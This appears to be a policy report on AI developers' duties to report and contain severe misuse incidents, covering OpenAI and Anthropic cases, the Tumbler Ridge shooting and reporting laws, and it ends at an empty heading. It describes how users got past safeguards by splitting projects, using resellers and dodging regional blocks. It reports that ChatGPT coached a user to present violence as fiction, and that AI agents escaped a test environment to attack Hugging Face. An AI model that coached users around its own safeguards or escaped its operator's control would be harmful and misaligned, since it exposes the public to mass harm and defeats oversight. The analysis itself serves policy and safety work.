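# Obligations of AI developers to help investigate and contain severe misuse incidents

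## What counts as a severe misuse incident, and what only the developer can do about it

AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models and sell access to them, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Most people use these models for writing, programming or research. A few try to get help with hurting others, and the most serious cases involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Both OpenAI and Anthropic forbid such use, screen for it and close accounts when they find it.

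A developer's duties to the public after screening has failed are much less settled. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation of July 2026, reported that US law does not generally require AI companies to alert the authorities to such requests, and that OpenAI had banned accounts over them without telling the police. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to report certain incidents. Researchers and legislators have proposed duties that go further. These proposals attach different duties to different events, so readers need definitions of both before they can judge the proposals.

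### Which events count

A severe misuse incident occurs when a person uses an AI model in a way that could contribute to mass harm, whether or not harm has followed.

People dispute the final clause. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defines a "serious AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to deaths, disrupted infrastructure or similar harms. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, supports this breadth. US nuclear, aviation and laboratory rules also cover near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. In 2024, one nuclear utility had to notify its regulator because a containment system had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested a meltdown. But Ortega objects that "could plausibly" gives an on-call employee no way to decide whether an event qualifies. He proposes that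 each developer write a "national security case" before release, a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk, and then report any event that weakens a claim in it. For example, a developer that had claimed its model could not coach a novice through an attack on the power grid would have to report finding the model doing so. Ortega concedes that this rule would require little reporting from a developer that makes few claims.

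Industry wants a higher bar for mandatory reports. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that near misses should be left to voluntary channels, because broad triggers bury serious reports under trivial ones. This is a fair objection to a broad reporting duty but a weaker one to a broad definition of an incident, since a developer might reasonably be required to keep records of an event it doesn't have to report.

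Of these events, the CBRN information leak matters most here. In such a leak, a model gives a user weapons-relevant help that is not readily available elsewhere. The measure is uplift, which is how much more able a person is to cause harm with the model than without it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) assesses uplift by the speed, scale and depth that AI adds to an operation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's threshold for help "beyond other publicly available research or tools" that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon.

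A model that recites a textbook has therefore leaked nothing, but the test is hard to apply. Anthropic explains in its account of its work on biological risk that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and that a website cannot help a reader who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure. A capable model can sort the reliable information from the unreliable and supply practical knowledge that specialists rarely write down. A leak could consist entirely of publicly available facts and still provide uplift through selection and troubleshooting, so a reviewer cannot determine whether a response was a leak just by searching for the same sentences online.

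Two related kinds of event fall outside the definition. One is a model acting outside its operator's control. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently with no human instruction. OpenAI was itself the operator, and there was no malicious user to find, whereas finding the user is a large part of the work after a misuse incident.

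The other is ordinary abuse, such as fraud, spam and abusive images. Some of it is appalling, but there is a lot of it and companies handle it with routine procedures. In the second half of 2025 Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against account bans and sent 5,005 pieces of content to the US clearing house for child abuse material. By contrast, when Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A biologist has to judge each one to pick out the few that might matter.

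### How information gets out

A hosted model runs on servers that the developer or its partners control. Every message and answer passes through those servers, so the developer can keep a conversation log, which records each message and answer with its time and account. The developer can also run a misuse classifier, an automated filter that scores each exchange for signs of danger.

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) sets out how these parts work together. The company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. If the model answers anyway, a filter blocks any answer it judges unsafe. The block triggers an automated review and, where needed, a human one. The reviewers can suspend the account and, in egregious cases, the company may notify the police. *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), also lists a team that quickly patches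 any weakness it discovers.

Each layer can miss misuse. Anthropic reports that users hide their purpose or split a project across many sessions so that no single session looks alarming. A classifier also catches only what its makers designed it to detect. Anthropic had aimed its biological classifier at known weapons that a novice might try to make, so two projects involving novel toxins passed largely unhindered. Tightening the filter can block legitimate research, since the same experiment may serve a vaccine or a weapon and the text may not show which. Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone cannot both permit the benefit and prevent the harm.

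Detection prevents a leak only when a filter blocks the answer before it leaves the server. If a reviewer finds the answer in the log a week later, the user may already have saved it, translated it or passed it on, and closing the account does not remove those copies. When Anthropic banned a weapons-engineering group in Yemen, for example, the group had already built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

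Laboratory accidents are the usual comparison. According to Ortega, US rules require a laboratory to notify the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours when an engineered organism escapes containment. A laboratory that loses a vial can identify what is missing by checking its freezer against its inventory. A developer can't do the same when a model discloses a procedure, because the model still has it afterwards, and no search can establish that investigators have recovered every copy. This contrast is sharpest for toxins, chemicals and nuclear material, since a live pathogen can multiply once it is out. The developer's one advantage over the laboratory is that, if it kept the logs, it can read exactly what the model disclosed.

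A user who has a procedure for making a weapon still has to acquire what it requires and make it work. OpenAI notes that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one. An investigation may help before the user succeeds.

### Hosted and open-weight models

All of this assumes a hosted model. Some developers instead release open-weight models, which means that anyone can download the weights, the numerical parameters that training produces and that determine a model's behaviour. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that such models come with "no undo button". People can copy and redistribute the weights indefinitely, and can strip out the safeguards at small cost by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new data.

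When someone misuses a downloaded model on a private computer, the developer has no logs to examine, no account to suspend and no way to shut the model off. It can still explain how it built and tested the model, and it can decline to publish the next one. Ortega leaves open-weight models out of his proposal and suggests only that whoever hosts one might have the duty to notify.

Even a developer that hosts its model may not be able to see who is using it or what for. Some business customers use zero-data-retention services, under which the provider keeps no content from their conversations. Others build products on top of a model and know who their users are, while the developer sees only an identifier for each one. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page for software developers, explains that OpenAI may block an identifier over suspicious biological or chemical activity, and that the block works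 only if the customer stops the same person from opening a new account. Resellers put another company between the developer and the user. Anthropic found a platform that reached Claude through both grey-market resellers and zero-retention services, and whose operator was back within days of a ban. Here, "hosted" means that somebody could log the use and stop it, and investigators have to establish in each case whether anybody did.

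### What the developer has and what it lacks

After a leak from a hosted model, typically only the developer has the logs and the account data, such as email addresses, payment details and network addresses. Usually only its engineers can work out which safeguard failed and how, and therefore whether other users could take the same route. The developer is also usually the only one that can take the containment steps listed in *AI Security Priorities* (2026): revoking access, isolating the servers that answer requests, freezing customers' fine-tuning and rolling back to an earlier version of the model.

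The strongest reason for placing duties on developers is that police can't demand records unless somebody knows there is something to demand. Governments, UN panels and outside investigators used to uncover weapons programmes by piecing together recovered hardware and public sources, often late. A developer can see a programme while it is still being planned. In one of Anthropic's cases, a researcher told Claude to keep the identity of certain toxins vague in progress reports for a national programme, so the company could see what the reports would hide from their readers. Anthropic has an interest in presenting itself as indispensable, but the example supports the claim that developers can see information others lack.

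The developer knows almost nothing about the user's life. It cannot search a building, question a colleague or look inside a freezer. It often cannot determine intent, and Anthropic says it does not assert that the scientists in its five biology cases meant harm. Even the user may not know the purpose of the work. The Soviet Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Violent users may also leave out key details, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* accounts for conversations that never mention a target, a means or a time. A single company may also see only part of a project. The reseller platform, for example, sent a competitor's model the prompts that Claude would refuse.

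The developer also can't act beyond its own servers. It can establish what its model disclosed, but a government has to find out whether anyone acted on it. If someone had made a pathogen with a model's help, the response would involve measures like faster vaccine production and social distancing, which Ortega assigns to government.

### Five duties

"Helping with an investigation" covers at least five different obligations. The Frontier Model Forum separates reporting an incident from responding to one, and warns that neither works well under laws that confuse the two. Ortega separates notification, containment and the later inquiry into causes. A finer division is more useful because the duties are owed to different parties and become reasonable at different levels of certainty.

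| Duty | What the developer does | What it must know first |
|---|---|---|
| Report the event | Notifies a regulator that a defined event has occurred | That the event fits the definition; the user's name is not essential |
| Refer the user | Gives the authorities information about an identified user who may be dangerous | Enough about the person to justify the intrusion |
| Preserve records | Keeps logs and account data that it would otherwise delete | Only that something may have happened |
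| Admit investigators | Opens its staff, documents and systems to outsiders | Very little; the investigators come to find out |
| Contain | Closes accounts, repairs the safeguard, restricts or withdraws the model | Which route the user took |

A law can impose any of these duties without the others. A reporting duty alone only ensures that a regulator is notified, and the Forum is right that it creates no capacity to respond. The duties can also conflict. Closing an account stops further help to the user but also reveals that someone has noticed, which the police may not want yet. A short reporting deadline can force a company to describe causes before it has had time to find them.

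### An invented case

We will test each duty against one invented case. A user living abroad opens three accounts with an American developer of a hosted model. Over five weeks, the model gives the user biological help that is relevant to weapons and not available from any public source. The developer's classifier scores each message separately and blocks none of them. Nine days after the last session, a reviewer connects the three accounts, reads their logs together and realizes how much help the user has received in total. By then the oldest answers are more than six weeks old, and nobody has been harmed.

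The developer has the complete text of every session and the details the user entered at sign-up, which may be false. It does not know whether the user has a laboratory, or whether anyone else has the model's answers.

Much of this has a real precedent. In May 2026 Anthropic discovered that a researcher in a region it does not serve had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on avian influenza. Anthropic judged the uplift limited because its classifiers had restricted the researcher to its weakest models. In the invented case the user got more help, and the event is a CBRN information leak by any reading of the definition. The three state laws may still not require a report. According to Arnold and Llerena, three of the four kinds of event those laws cover require actual harm, and the fourth concerns a model that deceives its developer.

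## Cases so far and how the companies responded

No public case matches the invented one at every point, but several from 2025 and 2026 come close. In each of these, the company decided for itself whom to tell. Journalists citing unnamed insiders exposed the two main cases involving ChatGPT, while Anthropic chose which of its own cases to publish and how to describe them. Comparing the companies by their number of public cases would therefore penalise the one that disclosed the most.

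### Requests for pathogens and poisons

Hundreds of people asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons in the year from summer 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation published on 25 July 2026 and described in CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions*. Some asked how to spread a pathogen or alter measles to make the vaccine ineffective. Others asked about ricin, a toxin banned under international treaties. Specialists in biology and terrorism who reviewed the conversations found some answers accurate enough to kill and simple enough for someone with high-school biology to follow, Herald Business reports. Only some of those who asked received step-by-step guides, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*.

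OpenAI had reason to expect such answers. In the summer of 2025 it rated its new model, GPT-5, as high-risk because it could help people with little education create biological hazards. Staff kept finding troubling answers after the release, yet the company lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals also hindered health researchers. OpenAI had also learned that persistent users could get past its refusal rules over a long conversation.

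OpenAI found the accounts itself and suspended them. The conversations dated from early 2026, according to *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș* in the Romanian outlet Realitatea, but it is unclear how long each account stayed open after the first dangerous answer. OpenAI didn't tell the police. According to IBTimes UK, the company said it refers conversations when it identifies an imminent and credible risk of harm. After receiving an explanation of how to prepare ricin, one user reportedly mentioned wanting to kill their parents. Either OpenAI read "imminent" very strictly or it doubted that the user meant it, and outsiders can't tell which. In response to the investigation, a spokesperson said the company's safety measures had become "significantly stronger".

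It is harder to say whether any of these exchanges was a CBRN information leak. The reviewers judged whether the answers were accurate and easy to follow, but the definition depends on whether the user could readily have found the same help elsewhere. The Decoder treats that as an open question. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, summarises similar reporting in which experts cautioned that a chatbot alone does not make a complex biological weapon easy to produce. Developers responded that many of the tests in that reporting had used older models.

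Some of the people asking may only have been curious how the system would respond. The Journal found similar requests to Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and could not determine whether those users wanted weapons or were testing the chatbots' limits. Current and former employees of several AI companies told the Journal that requests about mass-casualty attacks were increasing.

Inc., citing the Indian Express, reports that Indian authorities arrested a doctor in 2025 who was plotting to attack crowded parts of major cities with a plant toxin, and that officials recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history. This account is third-hand, and it leaves unclear whether the model gave him anything useful or whether OpenAI had noticed him. It still suggests that a conversation log can matter to a prosecution even when the model's answers gave the suspect little help.

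### Anthropic's five biological cases

Anthropic published its cases in September 2026. It believes it was the first private company to publish evidence of its platform's potential misuse for biological weapons development. All five cases involve working scientists who got around the company's regional restrictions, and most of the projects had state backing.

| Research | How the user reached Claude | What Claude supplied |
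|---|---|---|
| A grant application for work that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous | A platform that served dozens of researchers and routed their traffic through the US | Nothing for the application, because the classifier blocked it; later, editing of research outputs |
| Adaptation of avian influenza to mammals | A private server in the US and a privacy-focused email account | Study planning, data analysis and editing, from Anthropic's weakest models |
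| A grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable immune defences | A reseller with more than a dozen customers | A complete draft in about an hour, from the far more capable Opus 5 |
| An atlas of venom toxins, with software to optimise them, for painkillers and other medicines | Evasion of the regional block | Help with developing both |
| Computational redesign of several toxins for a national programme | Evasion of the regional block | Research help and joint drafting of quarterly progress reports |

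The chikungunya case has Anthropic's clearest explanation of what prompted its investigation. In May 2026 its classifier blocked a request for help with the application, so the user received nothing. Anthropic still looked further because the application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute, and it discovered the whole platform. A developer that reviews only the answers its filters let through would have missed the platform.

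The delays are difficult to reconstruct. The influenza researcher worked with Claude for several weeks. The reseller's customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with it within days, and one of them produced the orthopoxvirus application in about an hour. A weekly review might interrupt the influenza project partway through, but the customer would probably have a finished draft of the orthopoxvirus application before the review reached it.

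Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases. It says it banned those behind the two toxin projects because the users had evaded its regional block. A scientist doing the same work from a country that Anthropic serves would not have broken that rule, so the company would have had to decide based on the biology alone. The biology gave it little basis for a decision, because the venom project had an explicit medical aim and its atlas covered both pain relief and paralysis.

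Within weeks of the ban on the chikungunya platform, its operator was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic learned more during this period than it had before the ban. It saw the virus research continue, in documents that emphasised what the modified virus had lost rather than what it had gained, and inferred that the project had moved beyond a funding proposal. Police sometimes leave a suspect's phone line open to learn more, but in this case Claude was still helping to edit the research while Anthropic watched.

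Anthropic says whom it informed about only one of the five biological cases, the platform, whose details it shared with government authorities and the other AI companies affected. For the other four, there is only its general statement that it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", so a reader cannot tell whether any government heard about the influenza project before September. Of the report's six conventional weapons cases, only the account of the Yemeni weapons group describes sharing information about that case.

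Anthropic is cautious mainly because a user's intent is hard to determine. It could more easily block malicious users and report them to the authorities if they all stated their aims, but it argues that those who do are usually unsophisticated, because a sophisticated user can present the same work as drug development. If that is right, a duty to report only users who express hostile intent would mostly catch amateurs. Anthropic concludes that advanced biological capabilities should go to vetted users through trusted access programmes, and that developers need to check institutions and retain data.

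Outsiders can verify very little of this. Anthropic withheld the countries, institutions and specific agents, partly because naming scientists who may have done nothing wrong could expose them to harm. That is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but it leaves readers dependent on the company's own estimates of uplift, such as its judgement that the influenza researcher received mainly clerical help. An inspector with access to the logs could test that judgement without publishing any names.

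None of the five accounts describes a weapon or an injury. Anthropic presents them as evidence that state-linked research programmes want American models and will try to evade restrictions on them, and it does not claim that Claude has made a biological attack imminent. The closest the report comes to physical evidence is a conventional weapons case, in which the Yemeni group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong.

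### GTG-1002 and later cyber operations

Harm is easier to establish in cyber operations because victims can discover intrusions into their systems. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it calls GTG-1002 (GTG is its internal label for "generative threat groups"). The operators used AI to carry out attacks autonomously, and Anthropic suspected that a state was behind the campaign.

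Anthropic reported that by September 2026 this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anyone can now download software that reproduces much of it. Closing accounts can disrupt a particular group, but it cannot stop others from copying the method.

The later cases show how little time a developer may have to respond. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, went from first access to bulk data theft at one software company within hours. In another case, they used one stolen credential to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In a third operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of extracting login data from more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours. A developer that needs nine days to connect suspicious accounts, as in the invented case, would connect them only after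 thefts like these were over.

Account records can also point to the wrong person. One attacker used an AI access key stolen from an earlier victim to attack other organisations for roughly three weeks. An investigator who only looked up the account holder would have found a company that itself needed help.

Anthropic told more people about the cyber operations than about the biological research, and in more detail. For some operations it published technical indicators that other organisations can search for in their own systems. Outside evidence also supports parts of its account of the cyber operations, but there is no comparable evidence for the biological cases. In July 2026 Microsoft described the technique that one Russian-linked group had used to infect the devices of hotel guests, and Anthropic's attribution of that group fits earlier public reporting.

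### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The Tumbler Ridge shooting case provides the fullest public record of a developer deciding whether to call the police. In June 2025, a ChatGPT user described scenarios involving gun violence, and OpenAI's automated review system flagged the account. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. Company leaders decided that the case did not meet the threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, according to Mother Jones' *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026). OpenAI banned the account without telling anyone outside the company.

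OpenAI later explained why it does not refer more users to police. It told Global News that police arriving unannounced can distress a young person and their family (*Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*, 2026). It also cited privacy, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). Both concerns are legitimate, and the harm falls mostly on people who would never have hurt anyone.

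On 10 February 2026 the user, aged 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. After the attack, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) with information about her use of ChatGPT. The public learned of the earlier warning on 20 February, when OpenAI confirmed the Journal's report.

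The ban also failed to keep the attacker off ChatGPT. She had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the RCMP released her name, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. OpenAI's systems for stopping banned users from returning had missed her. Even if OpenAI had given the police her details in June 2025, it would still have needed to find the second account to know what she did next.

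In a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, OpenAI promised to get better at detecting users who return after a ban and to prioritize the most dangerous ones. It also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and stronger procedures for contacting them when conversations cross into "an imminent and credible risk". OpenAI had applied that same standard in June 2025 and was still citing it in July 2026. Its later community-safety policy takes less explicit conversations into account, so its reviewers may now apply the same words more broadly.

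Nobody can show that a call from OpenAI to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the family home several times over mental health concerns. The attacker had built a simulation of a shopping-mall massacre on Roblox, a gaming platform, and had posted elsewhere about psychotic breaks and her interest in mass shooters. OpenAI's information would have added to what officers knew, perhaps enough to change their assessment. But officers would also have had to act on it eight months before the attack, without knowing a date or a target.

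In September 2026, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge attacker to present violent scenarios as fiction to get around its safeguards. The magazine did not describe its sources, according to *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the report shocked her. The federal government said it raised "serious questions" about OpenAI, and the journalist behind it was still waiting for answers from the company, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

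In November, that journalist, Mark Follman, gave Canadian readers an account of the chats. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes the chatbot as telling the attacker to "be clever about it". Later that month, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) covered a further allegation, that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the shooting. If the timing is right, some of this may have happened on the second account, after OpenAI had judged her too dangerous to keep as a customer. The logs could show whether it did.

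### Cases missing from the record

Other attacks have produced similar claims. Mother Jones reports evidence that the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 used ChatGPT extensively, including for tactical advice during the attack. A year after the shooting, Florida's attorney general announced an investigation into OpenAI. By early November 2026, Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* called the husband's lawsuit the tenth homicide case in under two years in which someone had accused the chatbot of helping, though that count evidently includes an attempted murder. These are allegations, but lawsuits and state investigations may force companies to disclose conversations they would not have published themselves.

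Professionals who assess potentially violent people told Mother Jones that they were seeing more cases involving ChatGPT and other chatbots. Most of this work is confidential, so outsiders can't verify the trend. One of them also warned that an individual case does not prove that the technology alone caused violence, because attackers usually have several motives and influences. That caution also applies to Tumbler Ridge, where ChatGPT's contribution to the deaths is uncertain.

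The companies' own reports cannot fill the gap, because they cover only selected cases. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it found rather than typical misuse. OpenAI based *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* on a selection of the accounts it had banned and called the result a "limited snapshot". In another report in the series, OpenAI notes that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages of an operation, as the chikungunya platform did.

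The known cases do not include users whom no company ever detected. The attacker's second account shows that such users exist, since OpenAI found it only because of a murder investigation. A biological project that never led to an arrest or an outbreak would give a company no similar reason to look again.

The Tumbler Ridge case became famous because a user whom OpenAI had flagged went on to kill people. To judge whether OpenAI set its threshold too high, one would also need to know how many users it banned for similar conversations and how many of them never hurt anyone. OpenAI could supply the first number from its own records but would need police help with the second.

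## Which events a developer must report, and how fast

OpenAI and Anthropic chose whom to tell in every case above. A reporting law removes part of that choice, but only for events that fit its definition. No incident-reporting duty now in force in the United States or the European Union clearly covers the invented case, in which nobody has yet been harmed. China's rule might cover it if the service had operated there. One bill before the US Congress would cover it, but another with a shorter deadline would not.

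The bill that would cover it is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 25 June 2026, according to the House's official record. The other bill is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dates its introduction to 23 July and still listed it as pending in committee in September. Neither bill had become law by early December, when Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) described states legislating without a comprehensive federal statute. Both bills lapse if they aren't enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

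| Rule and status, December 2026 | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Required contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, police or another suitable authority | Date, why the event qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use |
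| New York RAISE Act, takes effect January 2027 | Same definition as California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Little more than the date and a brief summary |
| Illinois SB 315, passed | Same definition as California | Arnold and Llerena give no figure | A state agency | Little more than the date and a brief summary |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its Code of Practice; in force | A serious incident, meaning one that leads to death or other listed harms | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Relevant information and possible corrective measures; the Code adds the chain of events and a root-cause analysis |
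| China's generative AI measures, Article 14, in force since August 2023 | Illegal content, or a user's illegal activity | No fixed number of days | The relevant government departments | No list |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill | Listed capabilities and behaviours, including CBRN uplift, and near misses | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief; sooner for imminent or ongoing risk | The Secretary of Commerce | Description, date of discovery, any suspected threat actor, safeguard failure, security implications |
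| FRONTIER Act, a bill | A critical safety incident, more broadly defined than in state law | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; police for the 24-hour notice | Date, why the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use |

### What counts under state law

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, as Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, point out. It covers four kinds of event:

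- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

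A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The listed ways this could happen include help with a CBRN weapon.

A CBRN information leak could qualify only as a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which requires the harm to have happened. The deception category doesn't fit the invented case because the user, not the model, deceived the developer. The developer would therefore probably not have to report the leak in any of the three states. California's 24-hour rule doesn't change this, because it only speeds up reports of critical safety incidents that pose an imminent danger. It doesn't cover events outside the definition of a critical safety incident, however urgent they look.

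A developer may have no duty to report misuse even after someone is hurt. On Arnold and Llerena's reading, the misuse category starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If a user poisoned ten people with a toxin that a chatbot had helped to prepare, the police would know about the victims, but the developer would not have to disclose the chatbot's role under these laws.

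Arnold and Llerena developed their criticism by examining the Hugging Face breach, and even that event did not clearly meet the deception category. OpenAI's agents might have deceived the company, or they might have used every available means to finish the task. The test was designed to measure hacking ability and, as far as Arnold and Llerena could tell, not to elicit an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to satisfy was materially increased catastrophic risk, because the breach had caused little financial loss and no injury.

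They also complain more broadly that the law requires a developer to know the answers before it reports, although the purpose of reporting is to get those answers. A leak would raise the same problem. A developer might need the authorities' help to find out whether the user had a laboratory, but state law doesn't require it to contact them until the user has caused mass harm.

Legislators had a reason to keep the category narrow, since each added trigger takes companies time and gives them another way to break the law by accident. But that reason is weaker because the reports require little detail. Arnold and Llerena argue that a law can have a wide trigger when its reports are this light, and that narrow triggers suit laws that require extensive disclosure. They also note that if companies report only mass casualties or enormous losses, the government learns little it would not have learned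 anyway.

### Europe and China

The EU sets a lower bar for harm but still requires some. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. A provider would therefore have to report a single fatal poisoning if its model had contributed to it.

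The Act does not set a reporting deadline in days. Its Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, allows 2 days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. Signatories must send further reports while the incident remains unresolved and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved.

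The invented case meets none of the harm conditions, so the developer would owe no serious-incident report. It might still have to inform the AI Office under a separate commitment in the Code, which requires signatories to update their safety report on a model when new facts materially undermine their justification for accepting the model's risks. Five weeks of undetected weapons-relevant help could easily undermine that justification. The AI Office would then learn about the failed safeguard from the updated report, which might arrive well after the police could have used the information.

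China requires AI providers to report illegal content and activity even when no harm has occurred. Under Article 14 of its interim measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the relevant departments. A provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activity must restrict or end the service as appropriate, keep records and report. A Chinese provider that found someone preparing a biological weapon would have to report immediately or almost immediately, whether or not the person had succeeded.

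The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they wouldn't reach the American developer in the invented case. They also cover far more than weapons, because "illegal" includes political speech that other countries protect. A legislature could omit a harm requirement, as the measures do, without covering such a broad range of activity. Article 14 requires the provider to discover illegal activity, not just dangerous information, so a Chinese provider would still be unsure whether it had to report the invented user, who may be doing lawful research.

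### Why the FRONTIER bill misses the leak

The FRONTIER bill starts from the state definition but removes the injury requirement for reporting unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, counts three of the bill's four triggers as requiring no harm. The fourth, "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", is the one that covers misuse by a person.

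The bill would therefore require a report within 72 hours if an outsider gained access to a model's weights, but would require no report if the same outsider used the model to plan a pathogen's release. This ranking of dangers is hard to defend, because stolen weights are dangerous largely because of what people could do with them, and in the hypothetical case someone is already using the model to plan an attack.

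As in California, the bill would require 24-hour notice to the police only after a critical safety incident, so the developer in the invented case would not have to notify them. An employee might still report the leak through the confidential channel that the bill would create for any member of the public to report critical safety incidents. But the leak is outside the statutory definition of such an incident, and the Under Secretary would have to review developers' reports but could choose whether to review those from the public.

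### Deciding what is public within 72 hours

The FRONTIER bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that a model outputs if it is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). Without some such exclusion, a chatbot that repeated an encyclopaedia entry on nerve agents could appear to create a catastrophic risk. Because foundation models don't count as public sources, a developer cannot call an answer public just because a rival's chatbot gives it too. California's law has a similar exclusion.

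Applying it would be slow. In the invented case, a biologist would have to read five weeks of conversations from three accounts, pick out the passages that matter, search journals, patents and textbooks, and judge the nearest match to each. The result would depend on whether the biologist compares individual sentences or the whole plan. A sentence-by-sentence search will find much of almost any technical conversation, but it will not find a whole plan that the model fitted to one user's equipment and corrected after each failure. "Substantially similar form" seems to favour comparing the plan as a whole, because scattered facts do not have the form of a plan, but the bill leaves the point open, and a company that would rather not report has an incentive to compare sentences.

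In three days, a specialist can form a first opinion but cannot search a scientific literature. The three days also start only when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred, and a developer could argue that it held no such belief until it had finished searching. If it decides that the information was public, it files nothing and the Under Secretary never sees the comparison. A mistaken decision not to report would therefore go unreviewed, although a mistaken report would get a review.

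The bill makes misuse reportable only after it causes harm, so this argument would take place after an attack. If a model helped someone kill 60 people with a chemical weapon, its developer could conclude that no critical safety incident had occurred because a library held similar instructions. Investigators would still want to know about the attacker's conversation with the model.

Congress could keep the exclusion but change when it applies. The bill could require a short notice within 72 hours whenever a developer's specialists believe the information may not be public. The full comparison with public sources could wait for an amended report, which the bill already allows. The developer would then have to show that the information was public, which is reasonable because it has the text and employs people who can assess it.

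### Three ways to widen the trigger

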